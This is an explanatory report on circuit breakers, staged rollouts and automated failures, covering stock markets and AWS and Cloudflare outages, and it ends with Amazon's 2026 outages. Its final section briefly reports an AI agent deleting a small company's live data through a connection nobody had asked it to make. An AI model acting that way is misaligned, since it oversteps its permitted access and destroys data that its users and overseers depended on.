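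After the Flash Crash, the exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, known as Limit Up-Limit Down. The band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes. It normally extends 5 per cent either way for large companies and the most active exchange-traded funds, and 10 per cent for most others. It is wider for shares below $3 and for some shares near the close. Nobody may trade outside the band. If the best price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes on every exchange. A share can still fall by more than 5 per cent in a day, but only as fast as its five-minute average falls, so the band works as a rate limit on price.

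A computer compares the S&P 500 with the market-wide thresholds every second and sends the halt messages automatically. In March 2020, however, the futures exchange in Chicago did not receive these messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. This manual link let futures trade briefly while the stock market was shut, which the Brady Commission had warned against.

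### China's four days

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, lost 45 per cent in three months in the summer of 2015. The regulator responded with a market-wide rule that took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5 per cent at 13:12. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) gives the halt as 13:12 to 13:27. The loss reached 7 per cent at 13:33, six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday the index fell 5 per cent in the first 12 minutes, and the loss reached 7 per cent about two minutes after the halt ended. The market closed at 9:59, after about 14 minutes of trading.

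The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the rule was not the main cause of the slump, but conceded that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", as quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). The regulator also acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell as the index approaches a threshold, which pushes the index there.

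### How an expected halt speeds up selling

Subrahmanyam described this effect two decades earlier in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In the model, traders who must sell for reasons of their own would normally spread their sales over time, because a large sale lowers the price more than a small one. When a halt seems likely, they sell early, before it can stop them, and their sales make the halt more likely.

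Suppose a fund has to sell a block of shares today. Each half, sold separately, costs it $2,500 in worse prices. Selling the whole block at once costs $10,000, because an order twice as large lowers the price by twice as much on twice as many shares. If the market closes before the fund has sold the second half, it loses $50,000. With p as the probability of such a closure, selling in halves costs on average

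2,500 + (1 − p) × 2,500 + p × 50,000

which is less than $10,000 only while p is below about 10.5 per cent. Above that, the fund does better to sell everything now. This lowers the price and raises p for every other seller, so the early sales can compound.

The distance to the next threshold largely determines p. If prices move at random with no overall direction, the chance of touching a threshold b percentage points below the current level is

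2 × Φ(−b / (σ√T))

where σ is the daily volatility in per cent, T is the share of the trading day remaining and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes a volatility of 3 per cent a day and a whole day's trading ahead.

| Position when trading resumes after the first halt | Distance | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| China: closure at 7 per cent | 2 points | 50 per cent |
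| United States: second 15-minute halt at 13 per cent | 6 points | 5 per cent |
| United States: closure at 20 per cent | 13 points | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

These chances do not account for any rush to sell, and higher volatility would raise all of them. Even on Monday 4 January, with only 93 of the day's 240 trading minutes left, the formula gives a 28 per cent chance. The fund in the example would therefore have sold everything on either day in China, but would have kept to its plan under the American rule. The next halt would also harm the American fund less, because a 15-minute wait is much less damaging than a closure.

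Another Chinese rule probably discouraged buyers. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* notes that investors could not sell a share on the day they bought it. Anyone who bought at 5 per cent down had to hold the shares overnight, even if the price kept falling. A halt gives bargain hunters time to enter the market, but this rule made buying riskier for them.

Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that covers two markets, a large one and a smaller satellite. As the halt approaches, some traders move from the large market to the smaller one, where prices become more variable. Halting connected markets together, as the Brady Commission advised, therefore does not prevent traders from moving between them before the halt.

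### A model without panic

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show that a halt can destabilise prices even if nobody panics and everyone has the same information. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy extra shares, and adjust their holdings continuously as prices change. If the market falls 5 per cent, it closes for the rest of the day.

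Once the market closes, an optimist with borrowed money cannot sell to limit a loss. Optimists therefore refuse to hold shares with borrowed money through the closure, and the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to hold only shares. At the threshold, the price reflects only the pessimists' opinion, even if they own little of the market's wealth. The optimists foresee this and begin selling before the threshold.

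In the main example, pessimists own a tenth of the wealth and expect growth 2 percentage points lower than optimists do. A quarter of the way through the day, the threat of closure lowers the price by up to 1.2 per cent. Volatility at the threshold reaches 6 per cent a day, almost double what it would be without the rule. Three quarters of the way through, when a closure would be short, the price effect is at most 0.3 per cent. The rule makes very large daily price ranges rarer but medium-sized ones more common.

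The model also implies that regulators who choose a threshold by counting how often past prices would have reached it will underestimate how often it will trigger a halt, because those prices come from a market without the rule.

Chen and colleagues deliberately left out of their model the problems that halts are supposed to solve, such as missing information and buyers who arrive slowly, so it can show the harm a halt does but not whether the benefits outweigh it. Even within these limits, the published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), finds that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall. A halt does more harm when investors trade mainly to share risk. It does more good when they trade on mistaken beliefs, because closing the market stops them from betting further on them.

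To test the model, the researchers examined trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the market approached a threshold, and that volatility rose faster near it. These results match the model's prediction, but the market was rarely near a threshold. From the introduction of the price bands to early 2021, the S&P 500 fell by 6 per cent or more on five days, all in March 2020, and volatility would have been high on those days under any rule.

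### What studies of China found

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, analysed second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index neared a circuit-breaker threshold, the chance of a sudden price jump rose significantly, while ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price move would be downward changed little. Traders demanded more immediate trades, but the supply of standing offers stayed about the same. Jian and colleagues found no such pattern in an earlier period without the rule, when the index also fell far enough that the rule would have halted trading.

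That comparison is useful, but they also argue that no major economic news arrived while the rule was in force. Shine's report of 7 January contradicts this. China's central bank had just set its weakest guidance rate for the yuan since 2011, and surveys that week had shown manufacturing shrinking for a tenth month. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so other investors had good reason to sell first. The regulator announced new limits on those shareholders the same day it suspended the halts, so later prices are poor evidence of what removing the halts achieved.

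Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, used more than 30 million observations of individual shares. Prices tended to fall further as the market neared the threshold for the 5 per cent pause or the 7 per cent closure, and the effect was stronger for the closure. This is consistent with traders fearing that they would be unable to sell, though the 5 per cent pause had already alarmed them by the time the index neared 7 per cent.

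Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts delayed price adjustment to information and contributed to volatility and speculation. By contrast, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. The disagreement cannot be settled with the available data because the millions of observations all come from the same four halts on two days.

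### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand small halts

The hardest test of the single-stock bands came on Monday 24 August 2015, after prices fell steeply overnight. The S&P 500 fund SPY opened down 5.2 per cent at 9:30 and was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

The New York Stock Exchange still opened shares partly by hand on volatile days. At 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of a study by SEC staff. The official index used Friday's closing prices for the rest, as it had in 1987, so it showed a fall of no more than 5.2 per cent when its shares had fallen about 8 per cent. The slow openings had in effect disabled the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading at a 7 per cent fall, though nobody had decided to disable it. Prices recovered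 within minutes, so the lack of a halt may have done no harm.

The bands for individual securities did trigger trading halts, 1,278 in all. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of about three each. Four fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts.

Dealers normally use arbitrage to keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. They cannot do this when many of those shares have not opened or are paused, because they cannot value the fund or sell its holdings. When the fund itself is paused, they cannot buy it either. Dealers facing these risks offer worse prices or withdraw, and the fund's price can then hit its band again. Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, said at a meeting summarised in SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee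 meeting* that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that were supposed to restart trading. The pauses were meant to give buyers time to gather, so they did little good if the main buyers did not return.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that, of three funds that track the S&P 500, SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the futures price. The third, an iShares fund, diverged from it, and trading in the fund paused twice. Between the pauses, the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times the usual size. All three funds held essentially the same shares, so the value of their holdings cannot explain the difference.

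The halts were not the only cause of the mispricing, and the order of events suggests that they prolonged it more than they started it. A fund pauses only after its price reaches the edge of its band, so something must have gone wrong before the first pause. The price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

Separate halts for each share can nevertheless protect the rest of a market. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that suspending a share might not improve trading in that share, but helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading to others when prices were falling. Pausing one share isolates it, which helps if the trouble started there. But a fund's price depends on hundreds of shares, so isolating some of them makes the fund harder to price.

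### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide rule had not stopped trading since 1997 when the Covid-19 pandemic set it off four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest S&P 500 level that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0 per cent | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6 per cent | −9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2 per cent | −12.0 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8 per cent | −5.2 per cent |

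The MWCB Working Group judged that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices moved less from second to second after the reopenings, and on the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together had about as much trading as an ordinary opening in January. The group included exchanges and trading firms, which were assessing their own rule. Its findings on timing and volume are easier to trust than its conclusion that the halts calmed the market, because volatility usually subsides after the first minutes of trading even without a halt.

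Outside studies are mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices just after trading resumed. It also found more trading, particularly more purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest, which a halt is meant to encourage. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious sign of malfunction as it approached the threshold and would probably have coped without the halts.

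The Working Group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent and then rebounded. On the four days with halts, it fell well over 7 per cent but never reached 13, although it came within a percentage point on 16 March. The thresholds therefore did not trap the price, but these movements do not show whether selling sped up just before a halt, as the theory predicts.

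Researchers at WFE, the trade association for the world's exchanges, examined that question more directly, using detailed records of trades and quotes. They found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading right before the halts. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and one of those came just a second after the opening. Traders therefore had little time to see these halts coming during normal trading. The fourth halt, on 18 March, came after the market had drifted towards the threshold over a couple of hours.

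The American and Chinese results may not conflict. All four halts in 2020 lasted 15 minutes, and the market was still far from the threshold that would have closed it. In China in 2016 and in New York in 1997, the next threshold was near and would end trading for the day, and all three times the market reached it within half an hour of reopening. A short pause seems much less likely to cause a rush when the threshold for closing the market is far away. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, because the market has never come close to it under the current rule.

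Chen recommends wider circuit-breaker thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, as China's is, and triggers based on signs of disorderly trading as well as on price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a mathematical model, that a trigger based on volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect. In March 2020, some exchanges extended a fund's reopening auction if its price fell outside set limits, and funds on those exchanges were less likely to pause again soon afterwards than funds on an exchange without this rule. The futures exchange has since begun reopening its contracts five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a current price to work from.

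### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Two other deliberate frictions operate on far shorter timescales and target the race to trade first. When the price of S&P 500 futures rises in Chicago, someone in New York is still offering SPY at the old price for an instant. The first trader to reach that offer makes an almost certain profit at the expense of whoever posted it. Trading firms therefore spend heavily to be slightly faster than their rivals.

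The exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of cable. It receives new prices from other exchanges without that delay and uses them to update customers' orders that are set to follow the market price. A fast trader's order therefore arrives too late to trade with those orders at the old price. Orders at a fixed price get less protection, because IEX does not update them for the customer.

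Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose a larger change, called frequent batch auctions. Exchanges now process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Under the proposal, an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price, so that traders would compete on price instead of speed. If ten traders spotted the outdated SPY offer within the same tenth of a second, the one who bid most would get it, even if another had arrived a few microseconds earlier. The owner of the offer would also have time to withdraw it.

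Neither IEX's delay nor batch auctions would do much against a cascade lasting minutes. If 1,000 automated trades each had to wait for the one before, IEX's delay would add about a third of a second to the whole chain. With batch auctions, each cycle would take at least about a tenth of a second, which still allows about 600 cycles a minute. Knight's router could have sent orders into about 27,000 successive auctions during its 45-minute malfunction. The mutual fund's algorithm in 2010, which ignored price, could have kept selling in every auction.

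Batching might help with shorter shocks. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that it would increase the number of shares on offer near the current price and so make very brief crashes less likely. A 50-millisecond burst of sales, like the one Hunsader blamed for the final drop in 2010, could fall within a single auction and meet all the buyers from that interval at once. But if there were too few buyers, the next auction would still follow a tenth of a second later, however far the price had dropped. The pause in E-mini futures that day lasted five seconds, the length of 50 such auctions.

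## Cloud outages spread by automated changes

A cloud provider's error can harm thousands of companies that run their software on its machines, whereas Knight's and Citigroup's errors hurt mainly the firms themselves. The companies responsible for three large outages, one in 2017 and two in 2025, published reports that give the times of the main steps to the minute. The reports are better evidence of how the failures unfolded than of how good the repairs were, since each company was assessing its own work. All three outages began inside systems that their owners had connected long before, so they provide evidence about running friction and stopping time, but not set-up friction. A smaller Cloudflare outage in February 2026 is more relevant to the main question, because it began when engineers automated a task that people had done by hand.

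### Amazon S3, February 2017

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a storage service called S3 that holds files for other companies' websites and apps. On 28 February 2017, an engineer was investigating slow billing for S3 in Northern Virginia. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, following an established procedure, the engineer ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed far more servers than intended.

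The lost servers also supported S3's index of where every file in the region was stored and the system that found space for new files. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Service returned to normal at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command. Other AWS products that relied on S3 also failed, as did outside products such as Slack and Trello, according to *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017). For the first two hours, AWS could not update its status page because the page's controls depended on S3.

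AWS kept the command but changed the tool that carried it out. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take any part of the system below its minimum capacity. The slower pace gives people time to notice a mistake. The minimum works even if nobody notices, as would the hard limit that Citigroup's London desk lacked. AWS also brought forward work to divide the index into smaller units, so that a failure would affect fewer files and a restart would be quicker.

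### AWS address records, October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS products depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numeric addresses of machines that can answer. Those machines change constantly, so AWS updates the addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so updates continue if one fails.

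Late on 19 October 2025, two Enactors in Northern Virginia collided. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address.
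4. The second Enactor deleted plans much older than its own, including the one that the first had just put in force.

At 11:48 p.m., DynamoDB's name therefore resolved to no addresses. The deletion also left the records in a state where no Enactor could update them, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The delay caused harm because it made the safety check out of date. One check was usually enough because the Enactor finished quickly. The slow Enactor would probably have done no damage if it had checked again just before each change, or if the clean-up had kept any plan still in use. The out-of-date stock figure in the warehouse example caused trouble in the same way. The collision also required more than one Enactor, which fits Perrow's argument that redundancy adds complexity.

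Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but problems continued for almost 12 more hours, until 2:20 p.m. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in AWS's most popular region.

One of the later problems was a feedback loop in AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines and stop using any machine that fails a health check. That morning, new machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so some working machines failed their checks. The software removed machines, put them back when they passed the next check, and then removed them again. This overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Connection errors began at 5:30 a.m., but engineers did not stop the loop until 9:36, when they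 turned off automatic removal.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the collision and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a failure. For another overloaded system, it planned a rate limit based on queue length. That limit would tighten as the queue grew, whereas the limit on the 2010 selling algorithm loosened as trading volume rose.

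### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and blocking attacks. About 20 per cent of all websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). One Cloudflare service estimates whether each visit comes from a person or a bot, using a file that lists the traits to look for. Attackers change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds this file from a database every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

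At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database to make it more secure and reliable. The database then began listing traits more than once (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally held about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. When a file arrived with more than 200, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. The first errors appeared at 11:28. Within minutes, a large share of the Cloudflare-dependent services that ThousandEyes (2025) monitors were failing.

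An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers did not get a good file onto the network until 14:30, partly because they had been applying the permissions change to the database gradually. For a while only some of the database's machines produced a bad file, so every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down too. The last services recovered at 17:06.

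Changing the database gradually did not contain the fault, because the resulting file copied the error in full to every machine at once. Cloudflare's limit of 200 traits was a safeguard against using too much memory, but exceeding it crashed the program that carried customers' traffic. Citigroup's hard limits, by contrast, rejected only the orders that exceeded them.

Friction also slowed the repair. According to Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (December 2025), security controls kept staff from tools they needed. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. The plan called for staged releases of changes to settings and data files, easier emergency access, and software that falls back on safe defaults when it receives a bad file.

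### Retry storms

The AWS outage continued long after engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses, and for part of that time the recovery work kept the system down. EC2, the AWS service that rents out computers, uses management software that must check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the night. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out and went back in the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". The software made no progress until engineers restricted incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting machines to empty the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

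In a 2021 paper, Nathan Bronson and colleagues called failures of this kind metastable. A trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. They regard the loop as the real cause, because many triggers can start it. Recovery usually takes a forceful step, such as a restart or a large cut in load.

A retry storm is a common example. Programs often repeat a failed request, which is sensible if the failure was a brief glitch. But if the service is overloaded, the repeated requests add to the load.

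Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. Each client waits one second for an answer, then tries again, making up to four attempts. A fault stops the service for a minute. Every attempt fails, so the load rises to 600 × 4 = 2,400 requests a second. After engineers fix the fault, the service can still handle only 1,000 a second, so its queue soon takes far longer than a second to clear. By the time it answers a request, the client has given up and sent another. The service is working at full capacity on requests nobody is waiting for, so the load stays at 2,400 a second.

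| Attempts per request | Load per second while all attempts fail | The service recovers unaided if normal demand is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Below 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | Below 500 |
| 3 | 1,800 | Below 333 |
| 4 | 2,400 | Below 250 |

If callers try each request up to four times, a service that seemed to have plenty of spare capacity at 600 requests a second cannot recover until demand falls below 250. Chains of services multiply the retries. If a program calls a second, which calls a third, which calls a database, and each caller makes up to four attempts, one user's request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. An AI agent that repeats failed tasks would add another layer of retries.

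Cloudflare had a small retry storm on 18 November. Soon after engineers restored the file, retries and a backlog of login attempts overloaded its customer dashboard from 14:40 to about 15:30. Cloudflare ended the overload by adding capacity.

### Longer waits, random timing and circuit breakers

The simplest remedy is backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 seconds. Suppose 10,000 programs lose their connection at the same moment and each keeps trying until it succeeds. If they retry every second, they send 10,000 requests a second. Once their waits reach 32 seconds, the average is only about 310 a second. But because the programs all started together, they still retry together, sending 10,000 requests in one second and almost none for the next 31. Engineers therefore randomise the timing, which is called jitter. If each program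 retries at a random moment within the 32 seconds, about 310 requests arrive each second, which the service in the example can easily handle.

Backoff works less well when new users keep arriving. With 600 new requests a second and up to four attempts at each, longer waits delay the extra load but do not remove it. Capping each client's retries at 10 per cent of its ordinary requests keeps the total load to at most 660 requests a second, and the service recovers by itself.

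A software circuit breaker goes further by stopping the requests altogether. It sits in the program that makes the calls and has three states.

- **Closed:** requests pass normally while the breaker counts failures. If, say, more than half of the last 100 requests fail, it opens.
- **Open:** the breaker rejects every request immediately, perhaps for 30 seconds, so the struggling service receives nothing from this program. Users see an error or an older stored answer.
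- **Half-open:** after the 30 seconds, the breaker lets a few test requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

In the example, a queue of 20,000 requests would clear in 20 seconds if every client's breaker were open. The breakers need slightly different timings, or they would all close at once and send a new surge. They also reject some requests that would have succeeded. If a tenth of customers' records are on a broken server, a breaker that opens at 50 per cent failures stays closed, while one that opens at 5 per cent blocks every customer.

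A trading halt also stops activity at a threshold, but the magnet effect has no obvious equivalent here because ordinary programs do not rush to send requests before a breaker opens. A breaker also cannot repair the original fault, so it could not have restored DynamoDB's addresses, though it could have helped AWS's services recover after 2:25 a.m.

### Staged rollout and the cost of waiting

Staged rollout is meant to catch the original fault before it spreads. Cloudflare already used it for new software in 2025. Each team decided in advance which measurements, such as error rates, would indicate a failed release, how long to wait at each stage, and what to do if something went wrong. A release went first to Cloudflare's employees, then to some free customers, then to growing shares of all customers. If the measurements worsened at any stage, the system restored the old version without waiting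 for a person.

Companies choose very different waiting times. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), from a pseudonymous engineering blog, reports that Amazon starts a change on one machine and takes most of a week to reach every region. Vercel, which hosts websites, releases a change to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of users, with six hours at each stage. The table applies Vercel's percentages to different waits, assuming that the first 5 per cent receive a change immediately and that engineers halt the rollout as soon as they find a fault.

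| Wait at each stage | Average delay before a customer gets a security fix | Customers reached by a fault found after 3 minutes | Customers reached by a fault found after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 5 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 5 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 6 hours | 18.6 hours | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |

If attackers are already exploiting a weakness, an average delay of 18.6 hours may do more harm than the occasional faulty fix. Cloudflare faced a similar problem on 5 December 2025, after researchers disclosed a serious flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. To block attacks, Cloudflare began gradually rolling out a change that let its firewall inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a separate system that changes settings across the whole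 network within seconds. From 08:47 to 09:12, the network returned errors that affected customers accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

The security fix was urgent, but turning off an internal tool was much less urgent. The engineers followed the standard procedure, which used an emergency off switch. Using the switch on this type of rule for the first time exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. An off switch is also deliberate friction, and it can fail if nobody has tested it in the situation where it is needed.

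Even short waits between stages might have limited the damage. In December, automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, three minutes after the change, and an automated test in November had detected trouble just as soon after the first errors. If both changes had been released in five-minute stages, the faults might have reached only the first 5 per cent of customers. The signal would have been weaker, however. In December, errors in 28 per cent of that group's traffic would have affected only 1.4 per cent of total traffic, so Cloudflare would have needed to monitor the group separately.

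Other faults take much longer to appear. In 2026, paddo writes, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes that had passed its internal tests. A six-hour wait would not reveal a decline that users notice only after weeks. The blog also describes an outage of Microsoft's Azure Front Door in October 2025, which lasted eight and a half hours despite a staged rollout and a saved copy of good settings. The bug appeared only when two versions of the control software handled the same settings, and no test covered that combination.

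Automatic reversal seems compatible with rapid change when faults show up early. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in one year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases, while keeping reliability above 99.999 per cent. Some of the reversals may have been false alarms, so the figures do not measure how many failures the checks prevented.

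### The repairs in 2026

Cloudflare's recovery plan included automating risky manual steps. One was removing blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare and no longer wanted it to handle, which staff had done by hand on request. On 20 February 2026 a new program took over this task. It queried another system for the blocks awaiting removal but left a value in the query empty, so the system returned every customer's blocks and the program began deleting them all.

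Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a program began withdrawing blocks of IP addresses at 17:56 UTC. By 18:46, when an engineer stopped it, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, and the customers using them had become unreachable. The program handled one block at a time, about 22 a minute, and would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all. This friction gave the engineer time to save about three quarters of the blocks. Restoring the rest took until 23:03, partly because the program had also deleted the settings of about 300 blocks.

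This is the most direct evidence from these outages that manual work can act as a brake. A person handling one customer's request would probably not have started deleting every other customer's addresses. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the failure. Yet the S3 outage began with a manual command, so keeping the work manual would not have made it safe. Cloudflare proposed a circuit breaker to stop changes happening "too fast or too broadly", which would keep the benefit of slow manual work without the labour.

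On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed the plan. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic reversal. If the bot-detection software receives a file it cannot read, it keeps the old one. If it has no old one, it lets traffic through unscored, which keeps websites online but may admit some bots. Cloudflare also created backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff. Staging still allows frequent releases. One system went through the process more than 50 times in a week.

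Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic, and the design makes that forecast plausible. On 26 November 2026, the company had a partial outage of its dashboard and related APIs, while cached files and security features kept working, according to an early notice on outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). The limited outage fits the aim of keeping failures small, but the notice gives no cause, and the dashboard might have failed alone even without the repairs.

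The evidence that Amazon's repairs worked is also indirect. A July 2026 copy of AWS's list of major outage reports shows none about S3 from August 2019 onwards, and none about any service after October 2025. That is consistent with the repairs having worked, but it does not show whether the minimum-capacity rule ever blocked a mistaken command or whether a comparable failure has tested the new limits on load balancers. The list is also selective, and Amazon had other outages in 2026, some linked to AI-assisted changes.

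## Amazon's 2026 outages and AI agents in live systems

Amazon's shopping site broke down several times in one week of March 2026, and managers responded by deliberately slowing some software changes. An internal note called this "controlled friction". The plan covered changes to systems Amazon already ran, so it mainly concerns running friction. In April, an AI agent deleted a small company's live data through a connection nobody had asked it to make. That case is more directly relevant to set-up friction.

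### Lost orders and a 90-day reset

On 2 March, Amazon's site showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in that outage, or about 17,500 a minute. Ending it an hour sooner might have saved a million orders, though some customers presumably placed their orders later. In all, the site had four high-severity incidents in a week.

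Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the systems behind Amazon's shopping site, devoted the regular operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. In a note to staff, he conceded that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and promised controlled friction for the most critical parts of the site.

The measures were to last 90 days and covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers' ordering and payments. Before changing one of these systems, an engineer had to get extra approvals, document the change in an internal tool and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central engineering rules. Canadian Occupational Safety describes the measures as temporary protection while Amazon built longer-term safeguards.

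All three measures act before a change goes live. They make a bad change less likely, but they don't make it faster to stop one that is already running or limit how far it spreads. Yet Amazon itself said that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. A staged rollout addresses that weakness more directly than a second approval does.

If the 90 days began with the meeting, they ended around 8 June. Neither Amazon nor the press appears to have reported whether outages became rarer or whether Amazon kept any of the extra steps. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the reset, because Amazon was working on the other safeguards at the same time.

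### Two accounts of the cause

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Roytburg adds that the trend went back to the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Both the newspaper and Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that senior engineers would have to approve such changes.

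Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

Much of this conflict comes from the two sides describing different things. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon's reply covered a few outages within one week. A change that an engineer types by hand on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written. The denial about approvals is also compatible with the reset, because the reported approvals depended on which system an engineer was changing, whether or not AI had helped.

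No one has explained why the reference was deleted. Whoever removed it may have thought it was wrong, or just embarrassing. Unlike AWS's reports on its cloud failures, Amazon's reply also gives no timeline for the individual outages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bad advice contributed to the six-hour outage or to a minor one.

Amazon blames the engineer rather than the AI for acting on the advice. It is reasonable to call the engineer's action the cause, but the tool had also removed some work that might have exposed the mistake. An engineer who finds a wiki page unaided can see how old it is and ask its owner whether it still applies, while one who receives only a conclusion drawn from the page has less reason to do either.

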